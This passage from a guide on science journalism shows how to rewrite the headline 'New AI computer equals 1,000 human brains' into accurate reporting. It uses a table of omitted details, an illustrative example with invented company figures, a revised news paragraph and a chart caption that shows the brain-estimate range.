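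Newer work suggests that openness can sometimes gain trust. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), Kerr and colleagues gave British participants either a persuasive message or a balanced one that disclosed uncertainties. Participants trusted the two messages equally when the subject was Covid-19 vaccines, and trusted the balanced one more when it was nuclear power. But those who read the persuasive message about nuclear power supported nuclear power more strongly, even though they trusted the message less. A bare claim such as "equals 1,000 brains" might also impress readers more than an honest range does, even readers who don't quite believe it.

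Some loss of trust would be justified, because an estimate of the brain's computing power deserves less trust than an unemployment figure.

### Rewriting "equals 1,000 human brains"

Suppose a company announces a computer that runs at 10^18 FLOP/s, and a newspaper prints the headline "New AI computer equals 1,000 human brains". The arithmetic is correct if the brain is estimated at 10^15 FLOP/s. The table lists what the headline leaves out.

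| Left out | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The precision of the arithmetic | At 8 bits, 58 of Nvidia's Rubin chips reach this speed. At 64 bits it takes about 30,000. |
| Peak or measured speed | A computer may reach only a small part of its peak in real work. |
| The brain estimate and its range | Carlsmith's range gives anything from 10 to 100,000 brains. |
| The sense of "equals" | Enough arithmetic for a brain's tasks is different from the ability to do them. |
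| Memory | At one byte per synapse, 58 Rubin chips could store at most a sixth of one brain's synapses. |
| The software and its results | The same computer could run a weather model or a chatbot. |
| The trend | Readers can't tell whether the speed is unusual. |

To rewrite the story, a reporter would have to ask the company for more facts, such as these invented ones. The new computer's speed is a peak rating at 8 bits, and the company's previous computer, two years older, had a quarter of that speed. The AI program on the new computer fixed 70 of 100 software faults that each take a professional about an hour, while the program on the old one fixed 40 of the same 100. When asked 20 times to plan a new piece of software, the new program never produced a plan that the company's engineers would use.

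The headline could then be:

> AI fixes 70 of 100 software faults in company's test, up from 40 two years ago

The headline now leaves out the brain and the computer because most readers would want to know the test result. The words "in company's test" show who did the marking. If an editor insists on mentioning the brain, the headline can include the range too: "New AI computer has 10 to 100,000 times a brain's estimated computing power". The range looks odd but is accurate, and its oddness helps readers see that nobody knows the figure well.

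The paragraph has room for the computer:

> The company's new AI computer can do up to a billion billion calculations a second, four times as many as the one it replaces. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need about four years to match one second of its work. The AI program that runs on it fixed 70 of 100 software faults that each take a professional about an hour, while the program on the old computer fixed 40. The new program is also a newer design, so the extra speed may not explain the improvement. The new program did badly at open-ended work, and engineers rejected all 20 of its plans for new software. The computer has 10 to 100,000 times the computing power that, by one researcher's estimates, would be enough to do what a human brain does, but that doesn't mean it can do what a person can. The world's fastest supercomputer passed the highest of those estimates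 in 2018.

The failed plans are there so that readers don't assume the program is good at everything. The brain estimate comes late and with its range, and the next two sentences address the conclusion readers are most likely to draw from it. An editor short of space can cut these last three sentences together without damaging the rest, but cutting only the final two would leave that conclusion unaddressed.

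A chart for the same story could have two panels, with computing power above and test results below. The caption has to explain the logarithmic axis and the brain estimate:

The top chart shows the peak speed of the company's AI computers, using 8-bit numbers. Each gridline is ten times the one below it. The shaded band shows one researcher's range for the computing power that would be enough to do what a human brain does. The top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom. A computer above the band can't necessarily do what a person can. The bottom chart shows how many of the same 100 software faults the AI program on each computer fixed.

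The band replaces the usual single line marked "human brain", so readers can't pick out one date on which computers caught up. Both panels should cover the same years, and the lower one should have an ordinary axis from 0 to 100, with no second scale. Two curves on one chart can look as if they rise together just because of the scales the designer chose.
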